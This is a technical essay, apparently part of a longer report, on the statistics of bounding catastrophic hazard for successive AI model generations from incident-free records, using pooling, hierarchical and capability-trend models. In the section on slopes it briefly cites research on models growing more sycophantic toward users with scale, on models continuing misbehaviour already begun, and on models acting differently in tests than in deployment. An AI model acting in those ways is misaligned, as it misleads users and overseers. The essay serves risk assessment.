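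Zhao and colleagues would restart the count after a significant change, such as a new software architecture, a thoroughly retrained machine-learning component or a move to another country. For smaller updates, they suggest that one might assume a constant failure rate as a first approximation, because a simple safety subsystem, separate from the learning components, may keep the overall rate steady while the rest of the system changes. An AI developer could try the same argument if its models could take irreversible actions only through a permission system that stayed the same across releases, but the developer would have to show that a more capable model could not get around that system.

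Small updates can still add up. If a developer makes twenty minor updates and each raises the hazard by 5 percent, the hazard ends up 2.7 times as high, although no single update seemed large enough to restart the count. Some AI developers use numerical thresholds to decide when a model needs a new assessment. A developer using such a threshold will detect the accumulated increase only if it compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, because none of the twenty updates would exceed the threshold on its own.

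## Partial pooling: letting each model have its own hazard

Partial pooling gives each generation its own hazard but still uses the older records to help estimate the newest generation's. The simplest way is to multiply the old hours by a fixed discount before adding them to the new ones. A hierarchical model instead estimates the discount from how much the AI models differ, which is hard when none of them has ever caused a catastrophe.

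### A fixed discount

Medical researchers often want to use some of the data from an earlier trial of a treatment in a new trial. *ANPP* (2024) describes a popular method for this, the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. The analyst takes the likelihood of the old data (their probability at each possible value of the unknown quantity) and raises it to a power a between 0 and 1. The old data have no effect when a = 0 and count in full when a = 1.

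For a clean record this is easy to calculate. If the newest model's hazard h had applied throughout the 900 million older hours, the probability of no catastrophe in them would be e^(−900h). Raising this to the power a gives e^(−900ah), and multiplying by the newest model's own e^(−100h) gives

e^(−(100 + 900a)h).

So discounting the likelihood is the same as discounting the hours. With a = 1/4 the old hours count as 225 million, the total is 325 million, and the 95 percent bound is 0.0092 per million hours.

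The assumption that hazard doubles with each generation gave the same figures. Discounting old hours to one quarter amounts to claiming that the older models, weighted by their exposure, were on average a quarter as dangerous as the newest one. A developer that counts old hours at one half because it seems a cautious round number is claiming that the newest model is at most twice as dangerous as that average, and should be able to defend that claim.

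The power prior and the hazard ratio agree here only because there were no incidents. Suppose the older models had caused four incidents in their 900 million hours. Raising the likelihood to the power of one quarter makes this equivalent to one incident in 225 million hours, which is the same rate with less evidence behind it. If the newest model is four times as dangerous, the old data should instead count as four incidents in 225 million hours, which is four times the rate. The power prior reduces the weight of the old data to reflect doubt about their relevance, but it doesn't adjust for an increase in the hazard.

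A fixed discount also lets the bound fall toward zero as the older models' record grows. If the older models had run for 9,000 million hours, counting a quarter of those hours would bring the bound down to 0.0013. That is right if the assessor is sure of the hazard ratio, but an assessor who is only guessing at it should not become ten times as confident because the old record is ten times as long.

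Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a discount that does level off. It is the one that gives the best average forecasts of the new data, and it makes N old observations worth E new ones, where

1/E = 1/N + 2D/d.

Here d is the number of unknown parameters, and D measures how far the old and new probability distributions differ, per observation. If D is zero, the old data count in full. Otherwise E cannot exceed d/(2D), however large N is. In one of Reznik's examples, the old success rate is 30 percent and the new one is 50 percent, and a thousand old observations are worth about six new ones. If the old rate is 45 percent, they are worth about 91. Old data centre the forecast on a slightly wrong value, and adding more of them only narrows the forecast around that value.

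Reznik's approximations need enough data to estimate the old rate, so the formula gives no figure for a record without incidents. The formula also requires a value for D, which Reznik suggests estimating from the spread among several earlier studies. Reznik finds that an estimate within a factor of ten is usually good enough. According to *ANPP*, Chen and Ibrahim showed in 2006 that the discount in a power prior corresponds to a specific variance between studies in a hierarchical model. Choosing a discount is therefore closely related to choosing a between-model spread, and the hierarchical model makes the choice of spread explicit.

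### Building the hierarchical model

The statistical model has three layers. In the first, generation i has its own hazard hᵢ, and the probability that it gets through its exposure Tᵢ without a catastrophe is e^(−hᵢTᵢ), as before.

In the second layer, the hazards come from a common family:

log hᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

The model uses logarithms because hazards are positive and tend to differ by factors. The median hazard in the family is e^μ, and τ is the between-model spread.

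The assessor knows neither μ nor τ, so the third layer is a prior for each. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of any combination of hazards, μ and τ after the clean record is proportional to

prior(μ) × prior(τ) × the probability of h₁ to h₄ given μ and τ × e^(−(h₁T₁ + h₂T₂ + h₃T₃ + h₄T₄)).

Averaging over everything except h₄ leaves a distribution for the newest model's hazard, and its 95th percentile is the bound.

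The older records affect the estimate of h₄ only through μ and τ. An assessor who already knew both would learn nothing about the fourth model from the first three, because the hazards are independent draws once μ and τ are fixed. When the assessor does not know them, long clean records are evidence that the family's median hazard is low, which lowers the estimate of h₄ by an amount that depends on τ.

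Suppose the assessor knows the median hazard exactly. Before the new model has any hours of its own, there is a 95 percent chance that its hazard is below e^(1.645τ) times the median.

| Spread τ | 95% limit on a new model's hazard, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 | 10 |
| 3 | 140 |

When τ is close to zero, every hazard is approximately e^μ and the last term in the formula is approximately e^(−e^μ(T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + T₄)), which is complete pooling. When τ is very large, even knowing the median exactly would tell us almost nothing about the next model's hazard, so we would have to estimate it from that model's own record and the prior. Values in between give partial pooling.

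### Use in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have used models like this for decades, because a single plant may see a given failure once in ten years or not at all. *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data* (Kaplan, 1983) describes the original version, in which the analyst applies Bayes' theorem once to many machines to get a generic distribution of failure rates, and again to adapt that distribution to the machine in question. *Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2005) calls such models standard practice and gives Germany's ZEDB and Sweden's T-Book, both reliability databases, as examples. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2003 handbook on parameter estimation as one of the works advocating them for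 the nuclear industry.

The method works well in an example from Kelly and Atwood (2008), *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, which covers 23 sources of data on how often nuclear plants lose their outside electricity supply. The sources recorded 29 such events in a combined total of about 330 years, and eight sources recorded none. The fitted family has an average of 0.09 events a year, and the sources appear to differ little.

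One of the eight sources had no events in 26 years. From its own record, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.11 events a year. Combining that record with the fitted family gives an expected rate of about 0.04, roughly half the average. The clean record lowers the source's estimate, but the events at other sources keep it well above zero.

A developer with four AI models would like to do this. The nuclear analysts could do it because they could estimate from 29 events how much the sources differed.

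### Littlewood and Wright's model for software

*A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) presents a hierarchical model for a situation much closer to that of the four AI generations. A team has produced several similar software products, none of which has failed, and wants to use this record as evidence that its next product will be reliable. Each product has its own probability of failure on demand, drawn from a common distribution whose shape the assessor doesn't know.

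In their main example, three earlier products have each handled ten million demands without failing. They ask for the probability that a fourth will handle its next ten million without failing. With one fairly uninformative prior the answers were:

| Evidence | Probability that the fourth product survives |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Three earlier products, each clean | 0.75 |
| The fourth product's own ten million clean demands | 0.96 |
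| Both | 0.99 |

The three earlier products together had three times as much incident-free exposure as the fourth, but they supported much less confidence. Littlewood and Wright call the improvement from earlier products modest. They see some value in the evidence because it costs the developer almost nothing, and adding it to the product's own record cut the chance of failure from 4 percent to 1 percent.

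The 0.75 figure barely changed across eight priors. Littlewood and Wright conjectured that after n clean products, the chance that the next one survives equally long approaches n/(n + 1) as the exposure of each grows. If they are right, three clean products support at most 75 percent confidence, however long they ran, and reaching 95 percent would take 19 clean products. The 75 percent limit is close to the 80 percent that Littlewood and Strigini's formula gave for three acceptable products.

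Stronger priors did change the result. An assessor who was already sure that the family's average failure probability was below one in 100,000 put the chance of survival at 96.9 percent before hearing about the three earlier products and 97.0 percent afterward, so almost all of that confidence came from the prior. Littlewood and Wright want assessors to have to defend such beliefs openly, and they would be suspicious of any similarity argument that claims more than the model supports.

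*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) separates the effect of more products from that of longer use. In its simplest example, every product is either perfect or fails once in a thousand demands on average. The assessor starts with a 5 percent probability that the development process produces perfect software less than 90 percent of the time. Ten failure-free products with 10,000 demands each reduce this probability to about 2 percent, even with the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. Increasing the demands to a million per product leaves it at 2 percent. Fifty failure-free products with 10,000 demands each reduce it to 0.05 percent, with a twentieth as many demands in total.

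An AI developer is in a poor position to benefit from this. It can add hundreds of millions of hours to an existing model's record in a few months, but its next model still has only a handful of predecessors.

### When every count is zero

A hierarchical model needs an estimate of the spread, which a record with no incidents can't provide. The calculation is simpler with a gamma distribution of hazards than with a log-normal one. A Gamma(k, λ) distribution, with λ in millions of agent-hours, has a mean of k/λ and a standard deviation of 1/√k times the mean, so a small k means that the models' hazards differ greatly.

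To find the chance that a model gets through exposure T without a catastrophe, average e^(−hT) over all the hazards it might have drawn:

∫ e^(−hT) × λ^k h^(k−1) e^(−λh)/Γ(k) dh = (1 + T/λ)^(−k).

The likelihood of the whole clean record is the product of four such terms:

(1 + T₁/λ)^(−k) × (1 + T₂/λ)^(−k) × (1 + T₃/λ)^(−k) × (1 + T₄/λ)^(−k).

Every term is below 1, and the product approaches 1 as all the hazards shrink to zero. If λ grows without limit while k stays fixed, the hazards shrink together and their relative spread does not change. If k falls to zero while λ stays fixed, the average hazard also vanishes, but the relative spread grows without limit. Both limits fit the record perfectly, so the assessor can't learn from it how much the models differ.

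Fixing the average hazard doesn't solve the problem, because the conclusion depends on which feature of the family the assessor fixes in advance. Suppose the average is 0.003 per million hours. If all four models have exactly that hazard, the chance of a clean record is 5 percent. If their hazards vary, the chance rises to 12 percent at k = 1 and 44 percent at k = 0.1, where they vary more. A clean record is then evidence for a family whose members differ greatly, because a family of mostly harmless models with an occasional very dangerous one will usually produce four clean records in a row. If the assessor instead fixes the median at a very low value, a clean record is evidence for less variation, because more variation now makes dangerous models more common in a family whose typical member is harmless.

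The same formula explains Littlewood and Wright's conjecture. Suppose each model has the same exposure T, λ is fixed, and the assessor considers every k between 0 and 1 equally likely. Let L = log(1 + T/λ). When T is many times λ, the chance that all the models are clean is approximately 1/(nL) for n models and 1/((n + 1)L) for n + 1 models. Dividing the second by the first cancels the exposure and gives approximately n/(n + 1).

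Statisticians have met this difficulty in other models of rare events. *Objective Bayes testing of Poisson versus inflated Poisson models* (2008) studies counts that contain more zeros than a simple model predicts. If every count is zero, the data can't identify the model's two parameters. If the analyst also tries to stay neutral by using a prior with no finite total, the posterior has no finite total either, so it isn't a probability distribution. The same happens with the four generations if the assessor gives all values of λ equal weight, because the likelihood approaches 1 as λ grows, and it would have to fall towards zero for the posterior to have a finite total.

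The spread in hazard across models therefore has to come from the prior. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) covers events in which several components fail together. Its results depend strongly on the prior when counts are zero, so it recommends giving ranges for the prior's parameters and reporting how much the results change. An AI developer could do the same with τ and publish a range of bounds.

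The prior on the spread can matter even when there are plenty of failures. In a second example, Kelly and Atwood reanalyse failure rates for digital control equipment, which vary enormously from source to source. An earlier analysis had restricted the spread parameter to between 1 and 3.5 and found an average failure rate of 0.29. Allowing any value from 0 to 5 raised the average to 1.1, while the median stayed at 0.007 and the 95th percentile rose only from 0.49 to 0.55. The increase came from a small number of possible sources with extremely high failure rates. The data contained very little information about these sources, which are the ones that matter most for catastrophic risk.

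### A mixture worked by hand

A simpler statistical model replaces the continuous spread with two possibilities. Either the newest AI model shares the hazard of the older ones, or there has been a break and it has its own hazard. We can treat the first three generations as one old model with 900 million clean hours and give the two possibilities even odds.

Each separate hazard has a Gamma(1, 10) prior, which has a mean of 0.1 catastrophes per million hours and carries as much weight as 10 million clean hours. With k = 1, the chance of a clean record over exposure T is 10/(10 + T).

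If the models share a hazard, the chance that all 1,000 million hours are clean is 10/1,010, or 0.0099. If there was a break, two separate hazards both have to produce clean records, and the chance is (10/910) × (10/110), or 0.0010. The prior odds are even, so the posterior probability of sharing is

0.0099/(0.0099 + 0.0010) = 0.91.

The probability that the newest model's hazard exceeds some value h is then

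0.908 × e^(−1,010h) + 0.092 × e^(−110h).

Setting this expression to 0.05 gives a 95 percent bound of about 0.006. At that bound, the first term is 0.002 and the second is 0.048, so nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility of a break. Setting the expression to 0.01 gives a 99 percent bound of about 0.020.

The next table repeats the calculation for different prior chances of a break. The first row uses complete pooling and the last uses only the newest model's record, both with the same gamma prior.

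| Chance of a break, before the record | After the record | 95% bound (per million hours) | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0046 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.0031 | 0.0055 |
| 25% | 3.3% | 0.0035 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 9.2% | 0.0059 | 0.020 |
| 75% | 23% | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 90% | 48% | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.027 | 0.042 |

With complete pooling, going from 95 to 99 percent confidence raises the bound by about half. If the odds of a break are initially even, the bound more than triples, because a break still has a 9 percent chance and a 99 percent bound can leave only a 1 percent chance uncovered. The bound falls back close to the pooled figure once the chance of a break is well below the doubt the assessor will tolerate. For example, a 1 percent chance of a break has little effect on the bound at 95 percent confidence, but it still matters at 99.9 percent.

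No fixed discount reproduces these results, because the old record counts for less when an assessor needs more certainty. An assessor would have to count the old hours at 44 percent to match the 95 percent bound with even odds, and at 13 percent to match the 99 percent bound.

More exposure from older models barely lowers the bounds. Even if those models had run forever without a catastrophe, the 95 percent bound would fall only from 0.0059 to 0.0046, and the 99 percent bound from 0.020 to 0.019. With a fixed discount, the bounds would not level off in this way.

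On release day the newest model has no hours, so the record gives no information about whether it resembles the older ones, and the odds of a break are still even. The mixture's 95 percent bound is 0.23 per million hours, which is 70 times the pooled bound and not much better than the 0.30 that the prior gives without any record.

### Why silence is poor evidence of similarity

In the mixture, the clean record moved the assessor from even odds to 91 percent confidence that the models share a hazard. That shift doesn't by itself show that the models are alike, because its size depends on how dangerous the assessor expected them to be. At the prior's average hazard, the newest model would have caused about ten catastrophes in its 100 million hours, so its clean record is surprising. If the models share a hazard, one unexpectedly low value explains the whole record, whereas a break between models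 requires two.

If the prior is Gamma(1, λ), the record favours sharing by a factor of

(λ + 900)(λ + 100)/(λ(λ + 1,000)).

| Average hazard expected beforehand (per million hours) | Factor in favour of sharing | Chance of sharing, from even odds | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 99% | 0.0032 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 91% | 0.0059 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 65% | 0.0098 |
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 51% | 0.0022 |

Oddly, of the assessors in the first and third rows, the one who initially expected a hundred times as many catastrophes ends up with a bound only a third as high. That assessor finds the incident-free record more surprising, so they favor the explanation that needs only one surprise and give the newest model nearly full credit for the older models' hours. In the last row, the record hardly changes the odds, and the bound is low mainly because the prior alone gives 0.003.

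A developer that expected all its models to be fairly safe has therefore learned almost nothing from the incident-free record about whether they are equally safe. For evidence that two models are alike, the developer needs data on something that happens often enough to compare, such as lesser failures or test results, and an argument connecting it to catastrophes.

### Models that come in order

Littlewood and colleagues name two main drawbacks of two-stage models. The assessor has to supply a complete prior for the family, a problem that becomes clear when the models have had no incidents. The assessor also has to show that the old systems are similar enough to the new one, which is often hard for software.

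With successive AI models, the second drawback is worse than a lack of information, because the assessor already knows the order of the models. A hierarchical model ignores that order by treating them as exchangeable. It therefore gives the newest of four models a one in four chance of being the most dangerous, even if hazard rises with each generation, which would make the newest certain to be the most dangerous.

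Suppose hazard doubles with each new model, and the first three models have hazards of 1, 2 and 4 in some unit. An assessor who knew these hazards would put the family's median at about 2. The fourth model's hazard is 8. With τ = 0.7, the hierarchical model gives only about a 2 percent chance of a hazard that high or higher, even though 8 continues the doubling. A larger τ would raise that probability, but it would also raise the probability that the fourth model's hazard is as low as 0.5, which nobody expects.

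Littlewood and Wright knowingly left out any trend and described this as conservative. They had in mind developers whose products get more reliable with practice. Ignoring the trend is cautious in that case, but it is optimistic for AI models whose growing capability may raise their hazard.

Reznik points out that a constant discount is best when the old and new data differ by a fixed amount, but that if the quantity keeps drifting, it makes sense to give older data less weight. The effective exposure for a doubling hazard already does this.

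The hierarchical model can also account for the order of the models. The assessor replaces the single median μ with a trend across generations, and applies τ only to each model's departure from that trend. The assessor might reasonably treat those departures as exchangeable, since perhaps nobody knows in advance which models will be more dangerous than the trend predicts. But the assessor can't estimate the trend's slope or τ from the clean record.

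## Adding a capability trend

The hierarchical model gave all the AI models a common median hazard, so it could not represent a steady rise from one generation to the next. A regression on capability replaces that median with a line:

log hᵢ = α + βcᵢ + εᵢ, with εᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²).

Here cᵢ is the capability of generation i. Capability is difficult to measure, but we treat it as known and let it rise by one unit per generation, from 1 to 4. The slope β is the change in log hazard per unit of capability, so each generation has e^β times the hazard of the one before. A slope of 0 means no growth, 0.69 means doubling and 2.30 means tenfold growth. The slope covers everything that changes along with capability, including safeguards. The intercept α sets the overall level, since e^α is the line's hazard at zero capability. The error εᵢ is generation i's departure from the line, which might occur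 because its safeguards were unusually good. The between-model spread τ is the typical size of these departures.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a line of this kind. Its capability scale starts at an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends at one that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In its main scenario, the danger per unit of capability gained grows ninefold from the bottom of the scale to the top, which puts three quarters of the danger in the upper half. Development also speeds up in this scenario, so the monthly danger of merely operating a model, before any safety research, rises about 1,200-fold in 18 months.

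### A random step from one model to the next

The line assumes that every generation multiplies hazard by the same factor, apart from the error. Alternatively, each model's hazard can be a random step from its predecessor's:

log hᵢ = log hᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ Normal(δ, σ²).

δ is the expected step, and σ measures how much the steps vary. If δ is zero, the new model is as likely to be safer than its predecessor as more dangerous. The steps accumulate, so the hazards of older models are a less precise guide to the new model's hazard. With δ = 0 and σ = 0.7, there is a 95 percent chance that the third model's hazard is within a factor of 4 of the fourth's, but for the first model the factor is 11. An assessor who knew the third model's hazard exactly would learn nothing more about the fourth from the first two.

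The random-step model and the regression make different predictions after a surprise. If one AI model turns out to be five times as dangerous as the regression line predicts, the regression still predicts that its successor will return to the line. The random-step model predicts that the successor will start from the higher level. The random-step prediction seems more realistic if the surprise came from a new training method that the developer will keep using.

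The assessor still has to choose σ. *A Probabilistic Framework for Estimating the Modal Age at Death* (2024) uses a related prior for death rates at successive ages, which penalises changes in the rate of growth. With the strongest smoothing, the log rates form a straight line, and with the weakest, the estimated rate at each age depends only on the deaths at that age. The death counts help to choose between these extremes, but a developer with no catastrophes has no events to guide the choice of σ.

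Analysts often use a shortcut that replaces σ with a discount factor. In a Gamma(k, λ) distribution, k behaves like a number of incidents and λ like hours of exposure. Each step multiplies both by the discount factor, which keeps the expected value the same from one period to the next while giving older data less weight. *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability* (2026) uses this method and notes that it was used in reliability growth testing in the 1980s. *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016) applies it to counts of arrivals in a network.

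With a clean record, this shortcut can put the upper bound on the hazard below the one from complete pooling, even though the assessor meant to trust the old record less. Suppose the assessor starts from the Gamma(1, 10) prior and discounts by half at each release. The hours end up at 326 million, almost the same as the effective exposure when hazard doubles. But the method also discounts the prior information that the hazard is above zero, so k falls from 1 to 1/8, and only incidents could raise it again. The 95 percent bound on the newest model is then 0.0022 per million hours, compared with 0.0030 from complete pooling. The 99 percent bound is higher than the pooled one, at 0.0054 against 0.0046.

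### Why a clean record cannot fix the slope

Returning to the regression and leaving out the error term, each hazard is e^(α + βcᵢ), and the chance of the clean record is

exp(−e^α × (T₁e^β + T₂e^(2β) + T₃e^(3β) + T₄e^(4β))).

Once we pick a slope, the sum in brackets is fixed, and we can make e^α as small as we like by lowering the intercept. So for any slope, a low enough intercept makes a clean record almost certain. For example, a clean record has a 99 percent chance if the newest model's hazard is 0.00001 per million hours and hazard never grew. The chance is the same if the newest model's hazard is 0.00003 and hazard doubled from each model to the next, or if it is 0.00008 and hazard grew tenfold each time. Putting the error term back gives the regression even more ways to fit four zeros.

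Statisticians call the general problem separation. *Solutions to problems of nonexistence of parameter estimates and sparse data bias* (Joshi, Geroldinger and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with coronavirus tests in Austria in March 2020. Three of 365 hospital employees and three of 444 nursing home employees tested positive, but none of 352 supermarket employees did. Comparing hospitals with supermarkets means dividing by zero, and two standard statistics programs could not give a ratio.

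*Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin, 2019) shows when Poisson regression, the standard regression for counts, has no finite best fit. This happens if the analyst can keep lowering the predictions for some zero counts without raising the prediction for any other zero count or changing the predictions for nonzero counts. When every count is zero, lowering α always meets this condition.

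A single catastrophe would still leave the trend uncertain, because the best-fitting slope depends on which generation it happened in. If it happened in the fourth generation, the best-fitting slope would be infinite, since that puts all the hazard in that generation. If it happened in the third, the best fit would have hazard growing 2.5-fold per generation, and if it happened in the second, the best fit would have no growth.

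### What the remedies assume

Correia and colleagues say the most common remedy is to drop a variable. Dropping capability leaves one hazard for all four models, which is complete pooling. They prefer to drop the observations that the regression can predict perfectly and estimate what it can from the rest, but with this record that would drop all four generations. They add that an analyst can still find a one-sided bound for a quantity whose estimate diverges to infinity. For the newest model's hazard, that bound is 2.996 divided by the effective exposure, which the assessor can calculate only after choosing a slope.

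Another remedy adds a penalty to the likelihood so that a finite best fit exists. Joshi and colleagues recommend one devised by David Firth. In a simple comparison of groups, it amounts to adding half an event to each group. For the Austrian tests, the estimated risk in hospitals is then 6.75 times the risk in supermarkets, with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 908.

For a line with an intercept and a slope, Firth's penalty adds one event in total and divides it among the generations. For the four AI models, the estimated hazard grows by about 56 percent per generation and reaches 0.0022 per million hours in the newest model. This slope comes entirely from how the hours are distributed among the models, because the penalty favours the slope that spreads the expected catastrophes most widely along the capability scale. If all four models had equal exposure, the estimated hazard would not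 grow. If the newest model had 400 million hours and the oldest had 100 million, the estimated hazard would fall by 36 percent per generation.

Joshi and colleagues recommend the penalty for data with at least three events per variable, but the AI record has no events. They also offer a correction that makes the total number of predicted events match the number observed. Applied to the AI record, this correction would set every hazard to zero.

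The assessor can instead give the slope an informative prior. Joshi and colleagues do this by stating a plausible range for the ratio between two rates. For example, a 95 percent range from 1/1000 to 1000 gives a standard deviation of log(1000)/1.96, or 3.5, on the log scale. The width of the range can change the conclusion. Their data on 2,405 dental implants included 37 haematological complications, none in light smokers. With the range from 1/1000 to 1000, light smokers had an estimated 0.11 times the complication rate of non-smokers, with a 95 percent interval from 0.003 to 0.87. With a range from 1/50 to 50, the estimate was 0.24 and the interval ran from 0.03 to 1.06, which includes equal rates.

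The 37 complications in other patients at least provided data for estimating the overall level of risk. With no catastrophes in any generation, the estimated level can still fall to zero even with a prior on the slope, so the assessor also needs a prior on the level.

### Where the prior is anchored

A prior on the level has to apply to a particular model, called its anchor. Suppose an assessor gives even odds to no growth and to tenfold growth per generation, and uses the Gamma(1, 10) prior, which has a mean of 0.1 catastrophes per million hours.

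If the assessor applies this prior to the newest model and assumes no growth, the effective exposure is 1,000 million hours and the chance of a clean record is 10/1,010, or 0.0099. With tenfold growth, the effective exposure is only 123.4 million hours and the chance is 10/133.4, or 0.075. A clean record is therefore about 7.6 times as likely under tenfold growth as under no growth.

Now suppose the assessor applies the same prior to the oldest model. The chance with no growth is still 0.0099. With tenfold growth, each of the newest model's hours is as dangerous as a thousand of the oldest model's, so the record is worth

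400 + 3,000 + 20,000 + 100,000 = 123,400

million hours of the oldest model. The chance of a clean record is 10/123,410, or 0.000081, and the record favours no growth by about 122 to 1.

| Model the prior applies to | Catastrophes expected with no growth | Catastrophes expected with tenfold growth | What the clean record favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (newest) | 100 | 12 | Tenfold growth, 7.6 to 1 |
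| Third | 100 | 123 | No growth, 1.2 to 1 |
| Second | 100 | 1,234 | No growth, 12 to 1 |
| First (oldest) | 100 | 12,340 | No growth, 122 to 1 |

Both calculations apply Bayes' theorem correctly, but they start from different beliefs. A clean record favours whichever hypothesis led the assessor to expect fewer catastrophes. If the assessor's opinion of the newest model is the same whether or not hazard grew, growth implies that the older models were safer, which makes a clean record more likely. If the assessor's opinion of the oldest model is fixed instead, growth implies that the later models were more dangerous, which makes a clean record less likely.

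In an ordinary regression, the choice of reference point doesn't affect the predictions. Joshi and colleagues measured patients' ages from 50, so their intercept described a 50-year-old. Measuring from 70 would have changed the intercept but not the predictions, because they placed no prior on the intercept. When the intercept has a prior, moving the reference point changes what the assessor is claiming.

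An assessor can check an anchor by working out what it implies for the other models. With the prior on the oldest model, tenfold growth implies that the newest should have caused 10,000 catastrophes in its 100 million hours. The 122 to 1 in favour of no growth is therefore mostly evidence against an opinion nobody held. With the prior on the newest model, no growth implies that the oldest should have caused 40 catastrophes, which is hardly more believable. A prior mean of 0.0001 would be easier to defend. With that prior on the newest model, the evidence favours growth by only 1.09 to 1, down from 7.6 to 1. With it on the oldest, the evidence still favours no growth by 12 to 1.

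### A fifth model

Suppose the developer has trained a fifth model, one unit more capable than the fourth, and wants a bound on its hazard before release. The fifth model has no exposure, so its bound is the fourth model's bound multiplied once more by the growth factor.

| Hazard with each new generation | Bound on the fourth model (per million hours) | Bound on the fifth model | Chance of a catastrophe in the fifth model's first 100 million hours, at its bound |
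|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.0030 | 0.003 | 26% |
| Rises by 20 percent | 0.0042 | 0.005 | 40% |
| Doubles | 0.0092 | 0.018 | 84% |
| Grows tenfold | 0.024 | 0.24 | Over 99.9% |

The same record supports limits that differ by a factor of about 80. For the fourth model, the limits differ by a factor of only eight, because its own 100 million hours count in full regardless of the slope.

The bound also depends on the size of the step in capability. If the fifth model is two units more capable than the fourth, its bound is 0.037 with doubling and 2.4 with tenfold growth. Unlike a method that only counts generations, a regression on capability can allow for an unusually large step, such as the one Anthropic described between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. These figures leave out the error term, so they do not allow for a fifth model that is more dangerous than the line predicts.

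An assessor who is unsure of the slope can give it a probability distribution, such as even odds on no growth and tenfold growth. With the Gamma(1, 10) prior on the newest model, the clean record raises the probability of tenfold growth to 88 percent, and the 95 percent bound on the fifth model is 0.22. With the same prior on the oldest model, the probability of no growth rises to over 99 percent, and the bound is 0.0031. Two assessors with the same record, odds and prior distribution can therefore get bounds that differ by a factor of about 70, depending on which model they place the prior on.

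### Where a slope could come from

A developer could measure how lesser failures change with capability and assume that catastrophes change at the same rate. But different failures can change in opposite directions. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites a study of one family of models that read images and text. Between the versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, one type of error fell from 27.5 to 4.7 percent, while a tendency to go along with the user about what an image showed rose from 72.4 to 95.3 percent. The developer would have to say which of these failures resembles a catastrophe. The character of failures may also change. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned and acted, but the effect of model size depended on the experiment.

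Different slopes also bias a forecast. Canale proves that if total failures are a sum of types that grow at different steady rates, a line fitted to weaker models will underpredict the failures of stronger ones. Suppose one type occurs 100 times per million hours in every generation, while another starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold each generation. The totals for the first four generations are about 100, 101, 110 and 200. A line fitted to their logarithms predicts 210 for the fifth, but the true figure is 1,100. Canale also warns that a fixed evaluator may find a smaller share of the failures in stronger models, which would make the measured slope too low.

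Even the sign of the slope can depend on what the analyst compares. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would continue misbehaviour that had already begun. Release date predicted the results better than size did. Claude 4.5 Haiku avoided continuing in about 91 percent of cases, against 76 percent for the larger but slightly older Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The paper suggests that Haiku's more recent safety training is the likely reason. If safety training improves as models grow, a fitted slope combines the effects of size and safety training, and it will mislead when either slows down.

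A developer could estimate the slope by running the same stress tests on each generation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, and extrapolates from the most dangerous queries to a much larger deployment. Repeating this for every model would show how the forecast changes with capability. The developer would have to assume that the test queries represent later use, that models behave the same way in tests as in deployment, and that the tested behaviour and catastrophes become more frequent at the same rate.

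Electronics engineers face a similar problem when they test chips at high temperatures to speed up ageing. NASA (2023) describes a test of 231 parts for 1,000 hours each without a failure, and notes that translating the result to normal use requires an activation energy, which measures how strongly heat speeds up failure. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* assumes 0.7 electronvolts, which makes an hour at 150°C equivalent to 258 hours at 55°C. At 0.5 electronvolts, the same hour would be equivalent to only about 53 hours, and at 1.0 to about 2,800. A test without failures can't show which value is right. Chip engineers can measure the activation energy by heating other parts until they fail, but an AI developer can't run models until they cause catastrophes.

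A causal argument doesn't need any observed failures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides a route to harm into steps and asks experts how likely each step is to succeed with an AI model of a given capability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) did this for one step, developing and deploying malware. It showed cybersecurity experts the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical model could solve, asked for the probability that a criminal group using the model would succeed at that step, and repeated the question with harder tasks.

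Small changes at each step can produce a steep slope. If a catastrophe requires four steps in a row and a new model raises the chance of passing each from 10 to 18 percent, the whole route becomes about ten times as likely. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because once each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, perfect performance would raise the chance of completing the route by only about half. A straight line fitted to earlier models would then overstate the hazard of later ones, unless greater capability also led to more attempts or opened new routes.

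This approach assumes that the experts have found the important routes and can judge the probabilities. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts have personal biases and that there is little data on actual harm to check their judgments against. They also expect their method to underestimate risk when rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the harm.

### An explicit guess

The best argument for the trend model is that the other methods also assume a slope but leave it implicit. Complete pooling is this regression with β and τ both set to zero, and the hierarchical model sets only β to zero. A fixed discount on old hours implies some rise in hazard. With a trend model, the assessor has to state the slope, so a critic can replace it and see how the bound changes.

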